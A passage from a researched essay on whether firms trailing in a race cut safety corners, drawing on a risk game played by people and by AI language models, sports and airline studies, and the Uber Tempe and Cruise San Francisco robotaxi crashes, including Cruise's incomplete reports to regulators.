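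Still, the experiment has some advantages over company histories. It records every choice, including those that led to no setback, and the size of the gap is known exactly. But players couldn't quit, so the experiment can't test the discouragement effect, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. The stakes were a few pounds, and each player decided alone, with no engineers, board or regulator to object. Players could also see each other's risks. A robotaxi firm might well respond to a rival's recklessness in the same way, but it often can't see how long the rival's safety operators work or which tests it has skipped.

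### The same game with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven AI language models play the two-player game, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the 56% for human players. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

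The AI models also responded to different things. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group's choices and measured how much each variable contributed to its predictions. For people, the opponent's last move made up 48% of the total and the gap between the players 14%. For GPT-5-nano, the gap made up 44% and the opponent's last move 4%. Claude Sonnet 5 was closer to people, with 51% for the opponent's last move and 4% for the gap. These shares don't measure how predictable the choices were. When Pham and colleagues tested how well the fitted model could tell people's Safe choices from their Unsafe ones, it scored 54%, against 50% for guessing.

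Race position was studied more closely in games with three to five players, all running the same OpenAI model. In some races, the prompt described the company's executive as having one of six levels of risk appetite. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices by position, counting players tied for first as leaders.

| Model and prompt | Leader | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
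| GPT-5-nano, cautious executive | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, moderate executive | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking executive | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind if it was given no description of the executive or a cautious one, but more risks when it was ahead if the description was moderate or risk-seeking. Pham and colleagues suspect the same selection problem as in the human races, because players that keep choosing Unsafe end up in front. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano. For both models, the description mattered far more than position. In the five of seven models that were tested on the full scale of descriptions, moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

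These results are weak evidence about companies, and the models may not even have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report this test for the seven models in the main comparison. The study does show that the same race incentives can produce nearly opposite patterns in different decision-makers, so we shouldn't expect every laggard to behave alike.

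### Weightlifters, racing drivers and fund managers

Professional sport offers much higher stakes, and weightlifting is unusually useful to researchers because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight is a bigger gamble because it earns more if the lift succeeds but is more likely to fail. Researchers can therefore see how much risk an athlete chose separately from the result, whereas with robotaxi firms the public mostly sees results.

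Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used records of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete makes up to six attempts, and their rank can change after each one. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the same person at different ranks in the same competition, which separates the effect of rank from the fact that stronger athletes rank higher.

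Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place. The announced weight rose steadily from first place to sixth. In the estimates that deal best with feedback from earlier lifts, it was at least 1.8 kg higher in sixth place than in first, and in a simpler comparison it was about 0.9 kg higher. It then fell at lower ranks, and below about 17th place athletes took no more risk than leaders. An extra 1.8 kg is half the usual increase between attempts, but it lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about two percentage points.

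This hump shape fits models in which a close laggard gambles and a distant one holds back, such as Stafford and colleagues', better than it fits the version of Armstrong's model in which the weakest team is always the least careful. The gaps between athletes also support those models. Athletes added 1.2 kg when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and took off 1.2 kg when the reverse was true. Risk also jumped noticeably between third place, which earns a medal, and fourth, which doesn't, so what athletes stood to gain from moving up seems to have mattered as well as their rank. If coming second in the robotaxi race were nearly as profitable as winning it, a firm in second place would have much less reason to gamble.

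Genakos and Pagliero also found that, at the same announced weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first, perhaps because of the pressure of leading. So a leader can choose less risk and still fail more often than its choices would suggest, which makes accident records harder to interpret.

Unlike a failed lift, a crash in motor racing can endanger other competitors. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, studied crashes in NASCAR's top stock-car series from 1990 to 2003. They found that drivers crashed more often when nearby lower-ranked rivals threatened to overtake them in the rankings. This effect was larger than that of having higher-ranked rivals within reach, and it was strongest when the rankings changed little from race to race. The finding is close to the opposite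 of the claim about laggards, and it resembles Armstrong's result that a close rival makes the leader careless. But crashes are a less direct measure of risk-taking than announced weights, because another driver's mistake can cause them.

Formula One shows a similar pattern among near equals. Greve, a management scholar, describes a 2018 study by Piezunka and colleagues that found drivers of similar age and status were especially likely to collide, particularly when they were high in the standings and the season was nearly over. Neither driver in such a pair is clearly a laggard.

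Results from other contests are mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s in which mutual funds that were doing badly at midyear went on to make more volatile investments. That case is closer to a company's, since fund managers gamble with other people's money. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* tests the prediction that a trailing professional team will gamble at the end of a two-stage contest, when it has little to lose, and finds no support for it.

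### Airlines under financial pressure

Airlines are closer to the robotaxi case because they are regulated companies whose mistakes can kill people. The studies measure an airline's financial health rather than its position in a race. But the main rival explanation for Waymo's caution is that Alphabet could afford to be patient, and these studies help show whether that is plausible.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Because the margin is from the year before, the cost of an accident can't have lowered it. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes and conditions in Alaska.

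A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link is stronger and clearer when Rose compares each airline with its own average, which makes it unlikely that good managers simply produce both profits and safety. In that comparison, the same improvement in margin went with roughly a fifth fewer accidents at the smallest airlines in the sample but had no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may be able to raise money more easily, or that the regulator may watch them more closely.

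Researchers needed 30 years of records and nearly a thousand accidents to detect an effect of this size, and they only barely detected it, so no one could ever detect a similar effect from the crash counts of three robotaxi companies. Several earlier airline studies with less data found little or no link between profits and accidents.

Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. For small airlines between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. For large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents. But these counts are hard to compare, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Robotaxi disengagement counts have a similar problem, because firms count disengagements differently.

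Tougher competition alone doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous. The United States economically deregulated its airlines in 1978, leaving them freer to compete. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, found no decline in the industry's overall safety afterwards, and weak evidence that accident rates improved relative to their earlier trend. Safety regulation remained in place, however, so we can infer little from this about an industry whose safety rules are still being written.

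A later study contradicts the idea that the worst-performing firms are the most dangerous. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. BYU reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, which Madsen judged by its recent performance. For every 10% that results differed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents. Madsen attributes it to people taking risks, often without realizing it, to reach a goal they are close to.

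Rose's estimates imply that a small airline losing a lot of money is more dangerous than one that narrowly misses its target, while Madsen's imply that it is safer. The two studies cover different periods and different sets of airlines, and Rose assumed that risk changes steadily with profit, which would hide a peak in the middle. If Madsen is right, a robotaxi firm's safety may depend on how close it is to a launch date or revenue goal that it might just miss. A leader can be in that position as easily as a laggard.

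Neither study included data on maintenance budgets, training hours or managers' decisions, so neither can show that an airline dropped a precaution to save money. Airlines also face pressure that a robotaxi developer may not. Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to penalize an unsafe airline. Pedestrians near a test car aren't the company's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

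## Uber's self-driving unit and the 2018 Tempe death

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. Uber was far behind Waymo at the time, and in the months before the crash it had given up precautions that some of its staff thought necessary. This fits the claim that laggards cut safety corners, but being behind didn't necessarily cause Uber to give up the precautions. The crash investigation, a lawsuit and several leaks have revealed an unusual amount about Uber's reasons, and only some of those reasons have to do with the race.

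### How far behind Uber was

Wakabayashi, in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, reported from leaked company documents that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach its Arizona target of 13 miles per "intervention", its term for a disengagement. Uber trailed both of its main rivals. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles per disengagement in California for 2017, and The Lowdown Blog (2018) put Cruise's figure at 1,250 miles.

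Dividing one number by the other makes Waymo look about 430 times better, but the companies counted different things. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* explains that Uber's figure could include times when the operator took the wheel near the end of a trip. Google's reports to California left out thousands of disengagements a year that it considered routine. The companies also drove on different roads, and a cautious operator who takes over early lowers the average even if the software hasn't changed.

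Uber's self-driving cars were far behind Waymo's in March 2017, but the size of the gap depends on which interventions are counted. Uber's cars went less than a mile between interventions of all kinds and about 200 miles between "critical" ones, such as takeovers to prevent a likely collision, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017). Waymo's latest report at the time worked out at about 5,100 miles per disengagement, which is more than 5,000 times Uber's first figure and about 26 times its second. The second comparison is fairer because Waymo also left out routine events.

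### Pressure from the top

Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until June 2017, worried that a robotaxi company with no drivers to pay could undercut Uber's fares. He said in an interview, quoted in Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), that Uber had to at least tie for first place or "Uber is no longer a thing." In race-model terms, he thought the race was decisive and a rival's victory would be close to ruin.

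The best-known evidence of Kalanick's attitude comes from *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade-secrets trial in February 2018. Waymo alleged that Anthony Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 confidential documents before he left Google and founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. Uber bought Otto in 2016 and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving program. In February 2016, Levandowski texted Kalanick that "Second place is first loser." Levine and Somerville reported from the trial that when a lawyer asked Kalanick whether he agreed, he said he had first heard it from his high school football coach, "but yes". Levandowski later texted that he wanted a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can find", according to AP's *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*.

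These messages show how badly both men wanted to win, but they don't mention safety precautions. A shortcut could just as well have meant hiring a rival's engineers, the subject of the lawsuit. Uber denied using Google's technology and settled for $245 million in stock. More importantly, Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick stepped down a month later, both before the unit removed its second operator.

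An episode from 2016 is better evidence about safety. That fall, Levandowski told Uber's engineers to get cars ready to run in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel by January 2017. According to Anand, engineers objected that this was too aggressive, and Uber settled for a trial with two people in each car. So the engineers could still stop a reckless plan, but Uber began the trial without the testing permit that California required. On the first day, one of its cars ran a red light. Uber blamed human error, but the New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber took them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit.

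By the end of 2017 the pressure came from Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick. He had considered closing the self-driving unit before deciding that Uber needed it in the long run, according to a New York Times passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2018). He planned to visit Phoenix in April 2018, and the local team saw the visit as a critical chance to show progress. Uber also planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018).

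Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of the unit in 2018 and found that the unit's managers feared for the project and for their own jobs, some of which paid around $1 million a year. They prepared a demonstration ride for Khosrowshahi and a large public demonstration for the end of the year. In November 2017 the product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience", such as a sudden jerk or hard braking, per ride at the public event. Eight months earlier, Uber's cars had averaged one every 2 miles on one of their two Arizona routes. Some employees could also earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had such bonuses and that it had since ended them.

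Uber's poor position in the race created this pressure because people within the company had different interests, which race models leave out by treating a firm as a single player. The chief executive could close the unit, and the people running the tests would have lost their jobs if he had. They had a reason to gamble even if closing it would have been better for the company. A firm close to giving up could therefore be especially dangerous, which the discouragement effect alone wouldn't suggest.

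### The crash

The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in a modified Volvo SUV on a test route she had driven about 70 times. It was night, the street lights were on, and the car was going about 44 mph. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's data.

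| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object and vehicle, by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same two predictions, one after the other |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
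| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, too late to steer, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Gave up control as Vasquez grabbed the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company must have had some awareness of this hazard, because its training course had operators practice with dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

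Uber suppressed braking deliberately. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the system waited one second to check that the hazard was real and to let the operator take over, without signaling to the operator that it was waiting. It then braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

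A rough calculation from the speeds in the table and the NTSB's other data suggests that braking at 0.71 g from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the design also limited how fast braking could build up, which would have undone most of that benefit and left the impact speed at about 35 mph. So the one-second delay wasn't the design's only problem.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors.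 It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but it was switched off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

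### The precautions Uber dropped or never had

The table covers six precautions, including some that Uber never had. It lists a link to the race where there is evidence that Uber went without the precaution to catch up or show progress sooner.

| Precaution | Date | Uber's stated reason | Who objected | Link to the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second operator | Removed in September and October 2017 | A tablet made note-taking easier, and one operator per car let Uber run more cars | Operators, training staff and a manager, Robbie Miller | Yes, through Uber's explanation to the NTSB |
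| Volvo's emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Nobody, in the NTSB's account | None in the documents |
| Emergency braking in Uber's own system | Restricted in November 2017 | False alarms could cause dangerous maneuvers | Some engineers opposed putting ride comfort ahead of safety | Disputed |
| Operator monitoring | Infrequent until the crash | One supervisor said that Uber didn't want operators to feel spied on | Miller complained that bad operators kept their jobs | Only in former employees' recollections |
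| More than one lidar unit | One unit per car at the time of the crash | None in the NTSB's account | Nobody, in the NTSB's account | None in the documents |
| Safety division | Missing until after the crash | None in the NTSB's account | Nobody, in the NTSB's account | None in the documents |

Uber's removal of the second operator is the clearest case of cutting a safety corner, because its own staff considered that person necessary. Uber told CityLab (2018) that the second operator had only taken notes, which staff could do just as well afterwards from the car's logs. Two former operators disagreed, saying the second person had also watched the sidewalks and helped the driver stay alert. Jonathan Barentine, who trained operators in Tempe, told Wired that a solo operator normally suited only more mature software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the change.

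Uber denied that cost was a factor. But it told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road, and former employees told Wired that leaders were demanding hundreds of thousands of miles, and then millions. By late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. The industry treated mileage as a sign of progress, so the decision has a documented link to speed and a plausible link to catching up with Waymo.

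However, Uber removed the second operator while its technology was improving. Its cars drove less than a mile per intervention in March 2017, and a year later its target was 13 miles, while Waymo's figure rose only from about 5,100 miles to 5,600. The measures are poor, but they give no sign that Uber became less careful because it was falling further behind. It may have become less careful because better software made the second operator look unnecessary. Better software also makes it harder for the remaining operator to pay attention, since there is less to do.

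Five days before the crash, Miller sent a warning to the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He wanted a second operator back in every car and a much smaller fleet. The cars were "hitting things every 15,000 miles", he wrote, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Uber had therefore been warned about the problem, although five days was a short time to act on it.

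The evidence about emergency braking is harder to interpret. Two days after the product team set its limit on bad experiences, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the system's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said this was for safety, because such a maneuver could endanger other drivers if the operator didn't take over in time. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. Some employees told Business Insider that the real aim was at least partly to give Khosrowshahi a smoother ride.

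The engineers' stated reason is credible. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, and that kind of crash is more likely when a car brakes for no visible reason. Safety and comfort may both have been motives, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow is dangerous for the driver behind and unpleasant for the passenger. The document and the email were two days apart, which is suggestive but doesn't show that comfort was the motive.

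Uber also had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking, which Volvo confirmed. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working out priorities with Volvo. It could presumably have done so earlier if it had been willing to take the time. But there is no evidence that an engineer asked for these fixes and a manager refused, so switching off the braking is a weaker example of a cut corner than removing the second operator.

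Uber neglected its own policy on monitoring operators. Every car had a camera facing the operator, and managers were supposed to check the videos at random. They told the NTSB that they did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. Wired reported that busy schedules and the rapid growth in mileage left little time for checks. That suggests a link to haste, but Wired's account relies on what people remembered four years later.

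Having only one lidar unit probably made no difference. The unit detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to interpret the data correctly. Engineers told Business Insider that the car was poor at detecting objects within a couple of meters, but that weakness didn't cause her death. There is no evidence that anyone at Uber asked for more units and was overruled, so using a single unit wasn't a case of cutting corners.

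The lack of a safety division is a more serious failing, but it has no documented connection to Waymo. The unit had more than 1,000 employees and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it. Instead of a formal safety plan, staff had a list of company values, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Managers who had never run a dangerous operation might have made the same mistake even if their company had been leading the race.

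4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that the main fault lay in the arrangements for the safety operator, because every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. It adds that worse software gives a careless operator more chances to cause a death, so Uber's technical weakness also mattered.

### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph instead of 45. Each car had two operators. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, after previously allowing ten hours of driving.

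Uber also changed the technology. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and Uber's system no longer waited a second before braking and braked hard even when it could only soften an impact. The software also kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

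Uber also set up a safety department that was independent of the development teams and led by an experienced manager. Any employee could now ask for a halt to testing. The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problems it had found, although Uber expected its full safety management system to take four to five years to implement.

Uber was still behind when it made these changes, and probably further behind than before, since it had spent nine months off the road while Waymo and GM kept testing. So trailing doesn't by itself make a firm careless. Uber was also still under pressure. Business Insider found that most of the same managers were still in charge, and at a meeting in September 2018 they heard that the unit had to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Yet in November 2019 the cars were still confined to the one-mile loop.

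This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Uber's position in the race, because other things also changed after the crash. Investigators were examining Uber's records, Arizona had barred it from testing, and it had good reason to think a second death would end the program. A model of how much care a firm takes can explain the reforms if it includes the firm's losses from its own disasters, but not if it considers only the firm's position.

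Within months of the crash, Uber's executives were split over whether to look for partners for the unit or sell it, according to ABC15. Despite the reforms, the company handed it to Aurora in 2020. By then Uber was behaving much more like the distant laggard that gives up than the one that gambles. It had been spending at least $600 million a year on the unit, so it might have sold even without the crash.

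## Cruise's expansion in San Francisco and the 2023 dragging crash

Cruise is a harder case than Uber because it wasn't clearly behind. When one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on October 2, 2023, Cruise trailed Waymo nationally but had driven more driverless miles in the city that year. There is also much less evidence that Cruise dropped precautions before its crash. The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But the firm was investigating what Cruise had told regulators, and it did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars or operations.

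### Was Cruise behind?

Cruise was the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and it expanded faster there than Waymo. Waymo drove only 70,000 driverless miles in the city in 2022, according to IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Driverless Cars May Already Be Safer Than Human Drivers* (2023), counted more than 4 million driverless miles by the two companies in San Francisco in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Waymo had recorded only 1.76 million there by the time it released a safety study that December, according to SFist (2023), so Cruise must have driven at least 2.2 million of the 4 million.

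| Measure | Cruise | Waymo | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public driverless service anywhere | 2021 | 2020 | Waymo |
| Permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | June 2022 | August 2023 | Cruise |
| Driverless cars in San Francisco, August 2023, by the companies' own figures | About 300 at night and 100 by day | About 250 | Cruise at night |
| Driverless miles in San Francisco, January to August 2023 | At least 2.2 million | At most 1.8 million | Cruise |
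| Miles in all cities, late 2023 | Just over 5 million | About 7.2 million | Waymo |

Crash rates are harder to compare. Lee counted 102 crashes in roughly 6 million driverless miles, but that total covers both companies. CleanTechnica (2023) published a commentator's rough adjustment of the two companies' figures, which favored Waymo and suggested that Cruise had far too many crashes. Cruise preferred to compare its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticizes that comparison because several of its methods probably inflated the human drivers' crash rate.

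In the fall of 2023, Lee compared Cruise's and Waymo's records in *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* (Understanding AI) and concluded that the evidence for Waymo's safety was still getting stronger, while the evidence for Cruise's was not. So Cruise probably had the larger San Francisco business but the worse driving. If it was a laggard, it was only slightly behind, and several race models predict that companies in that position will take risks with safety.

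### The pressure to grow

GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had predicted that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Traffic Technology Today. Between 2016 and its closure, Cruise earned less than $500 million in total and lost more than $10 billion, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

Cruise needed to operate in many cities to meet that target. It obtained permits for driverless rides in Phoenix in September 2022 and began work on a service in Austin. It also explored expanding to Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM's annual report for 2022 said Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible" but that safety would "continue to be the gating metric", meaning Cruise would expand only as safety allowed.

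It isn't clear how much of the pressure came from GM. Fortune (2024) and Quinn Emanuel both found that GM had largely let Cruise run independently. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture, led by co-founder and chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. According to the newspaper, Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber had dominated Lyft. This is the most direct evidence that rivalry with Waymo drove Cruise's pace, but it comes from unnamed people explaining a disaster in hindsight.

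Cruise had behaved differently in 2019, when it was more clearly behind. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers around Phoenix, mostly with safety operators, and Cruise had promised to launch its own service in San Francisco by the end of that year. In July, Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, announced that the company would miss that date because it needed to do more testing. He said that moving fast and earning the public's trust both mattered.

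If being behind makes a firm reckless, Cruise should have been more reckless in 2019 than in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise changed its chief executive in between, and because its cars may not have been able to drive without an operator in 2019, in which case the delay required little restraint.

By August 2023 Cruise was expanding quickly. A week after California let it sell driverless rides at any hour, its cars had two serious crashes within hours of each other, and the DMV told the company to halve its driverless fleet while the agency investigated (Lee, 2023, *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*). Cruise still wanted to grow, and its executives had arranged to meet the head of the DMV on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet. The dragging crash happened the night before that meeting was due to take place.

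### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal and walked across the Cruise car's lane. She stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's data.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
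|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her | Slowing |
| 1.8 | It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then began to pull over | 0 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop | No more than 7.7 mph since restarting |
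| 8.8 | It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet | 0 mph |

The Cruise car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its route planning didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide or that she might end up in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her, since people usually need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more time to brake.

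That conclusion is less convincing for a computer. Exponent says the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Yet it also calculates that the car could have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before it struck her. That was about two seconds after the Nissan hit her, a long time for software that had been tracking both her and the Nissan. Cruise later said its car had "unavoidably" struck her, a stronger claim than Exponent's finding that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

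The dragging was a separate failure, and an alert human driver would have avoided it by stopping to find out what the car had hit. Just before the impact, the sensors used by Cruise's collision detector could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The system classified the collision as a side impact. Its rules called for pulling over to the edge of the road after a side impact, but making an emergency stop after a frontal one.

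A mapping error made the dragging worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the car kept driving to reach a place to pull over. It finally stopped because of a mismatch between its wheel speeds. Its software had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but never recognized that a person was under the car.

From what is known, the car pulled over with a person under it because of a bad design flaw that Cruise hadn't foreseen. There is no evidence that an engineer had warned about this and been overruled, and these events don't show that Cruise had cut a corner before the crash.

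### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer worked out from the car's data that the car had probably dragged the woman, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met any regulator that day. Even so, executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car and didn't mention the Nissan, and one wrote that the company was "under siege".

Cruise had been telling reporters that its car stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Senior leaders discussed the dragging that morning and decided not to correct the company's public statement, and press staff kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon. The communications chief didn't want to prompt another round of coverage and argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

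Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. The table shows how this worked.

| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When it got its own copy of the full video | What Cruise put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out before the car moved again, and Cruise didn't mention the dragging | The same afternoon | Left the dragging out of its first two reports and included it on November 3 |
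| DMV | Cruise didn't mention the dragging, and the two sides dispute whether the full video played | October 13 | Left the dragging out of an email summary on October 3 |
| CPUC | Cruise left the dragging out of a phone call, and the two sides dispute whether it offered the video | October 19 | Mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, fire and police departments | The video played properly several times, and Cruise answered questions about the dragging | Not reported | Not reported |

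Cruise staff had expected questions about the car's second movement and had an answer ready. Before the call with NHTSA, one of the company's senior lawyers described the movement as the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes of the preparatory meeting. But the video failed, NHTSA didn't ask about the movement, and Cruise didn't volunteer the information. Some employees later said that a colleague had been relieved that the DMV didn't notice the dragging.

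The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse than the failed video. The form called for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for these reports, and he said he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one. But one of the people who had to approve the first report was the lawyer who had called the second movement the biggest issue that morning. The paralegal filed the second report without any lawyer reviewing it. (Quinn Emanuel dates it October 10, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates it October 11.) Cruise described the dragging in the third report only after GM had urged it to.

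Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Vogt and the other top executives had not kept track of what the company was telling officials, and had disbanded the crisis team within a day. But the law firm said the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. It argued mainly that Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video on October 3 if it had been trying to hide the dragging.

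In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The admission doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding, because the charge concerned the written report and the finding covered all of Cruise's dealings with officials. Companies also have strong reasons to settle such cases. But Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel, as Welch (2024) points out in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, and the law firm interviewed no regulators. The admission is a good reason not to treat the firm's more generous conclusion as settled.

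### Which corners did Cruise cut?

The Intercept reported in November 2023, based on internal documents, that Cruise kept its cars running even though it knew they might not take extra care around children and had trouble detecting large holes. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority and that no vehicle, with or without a human driver, could have zero risk of a collision.

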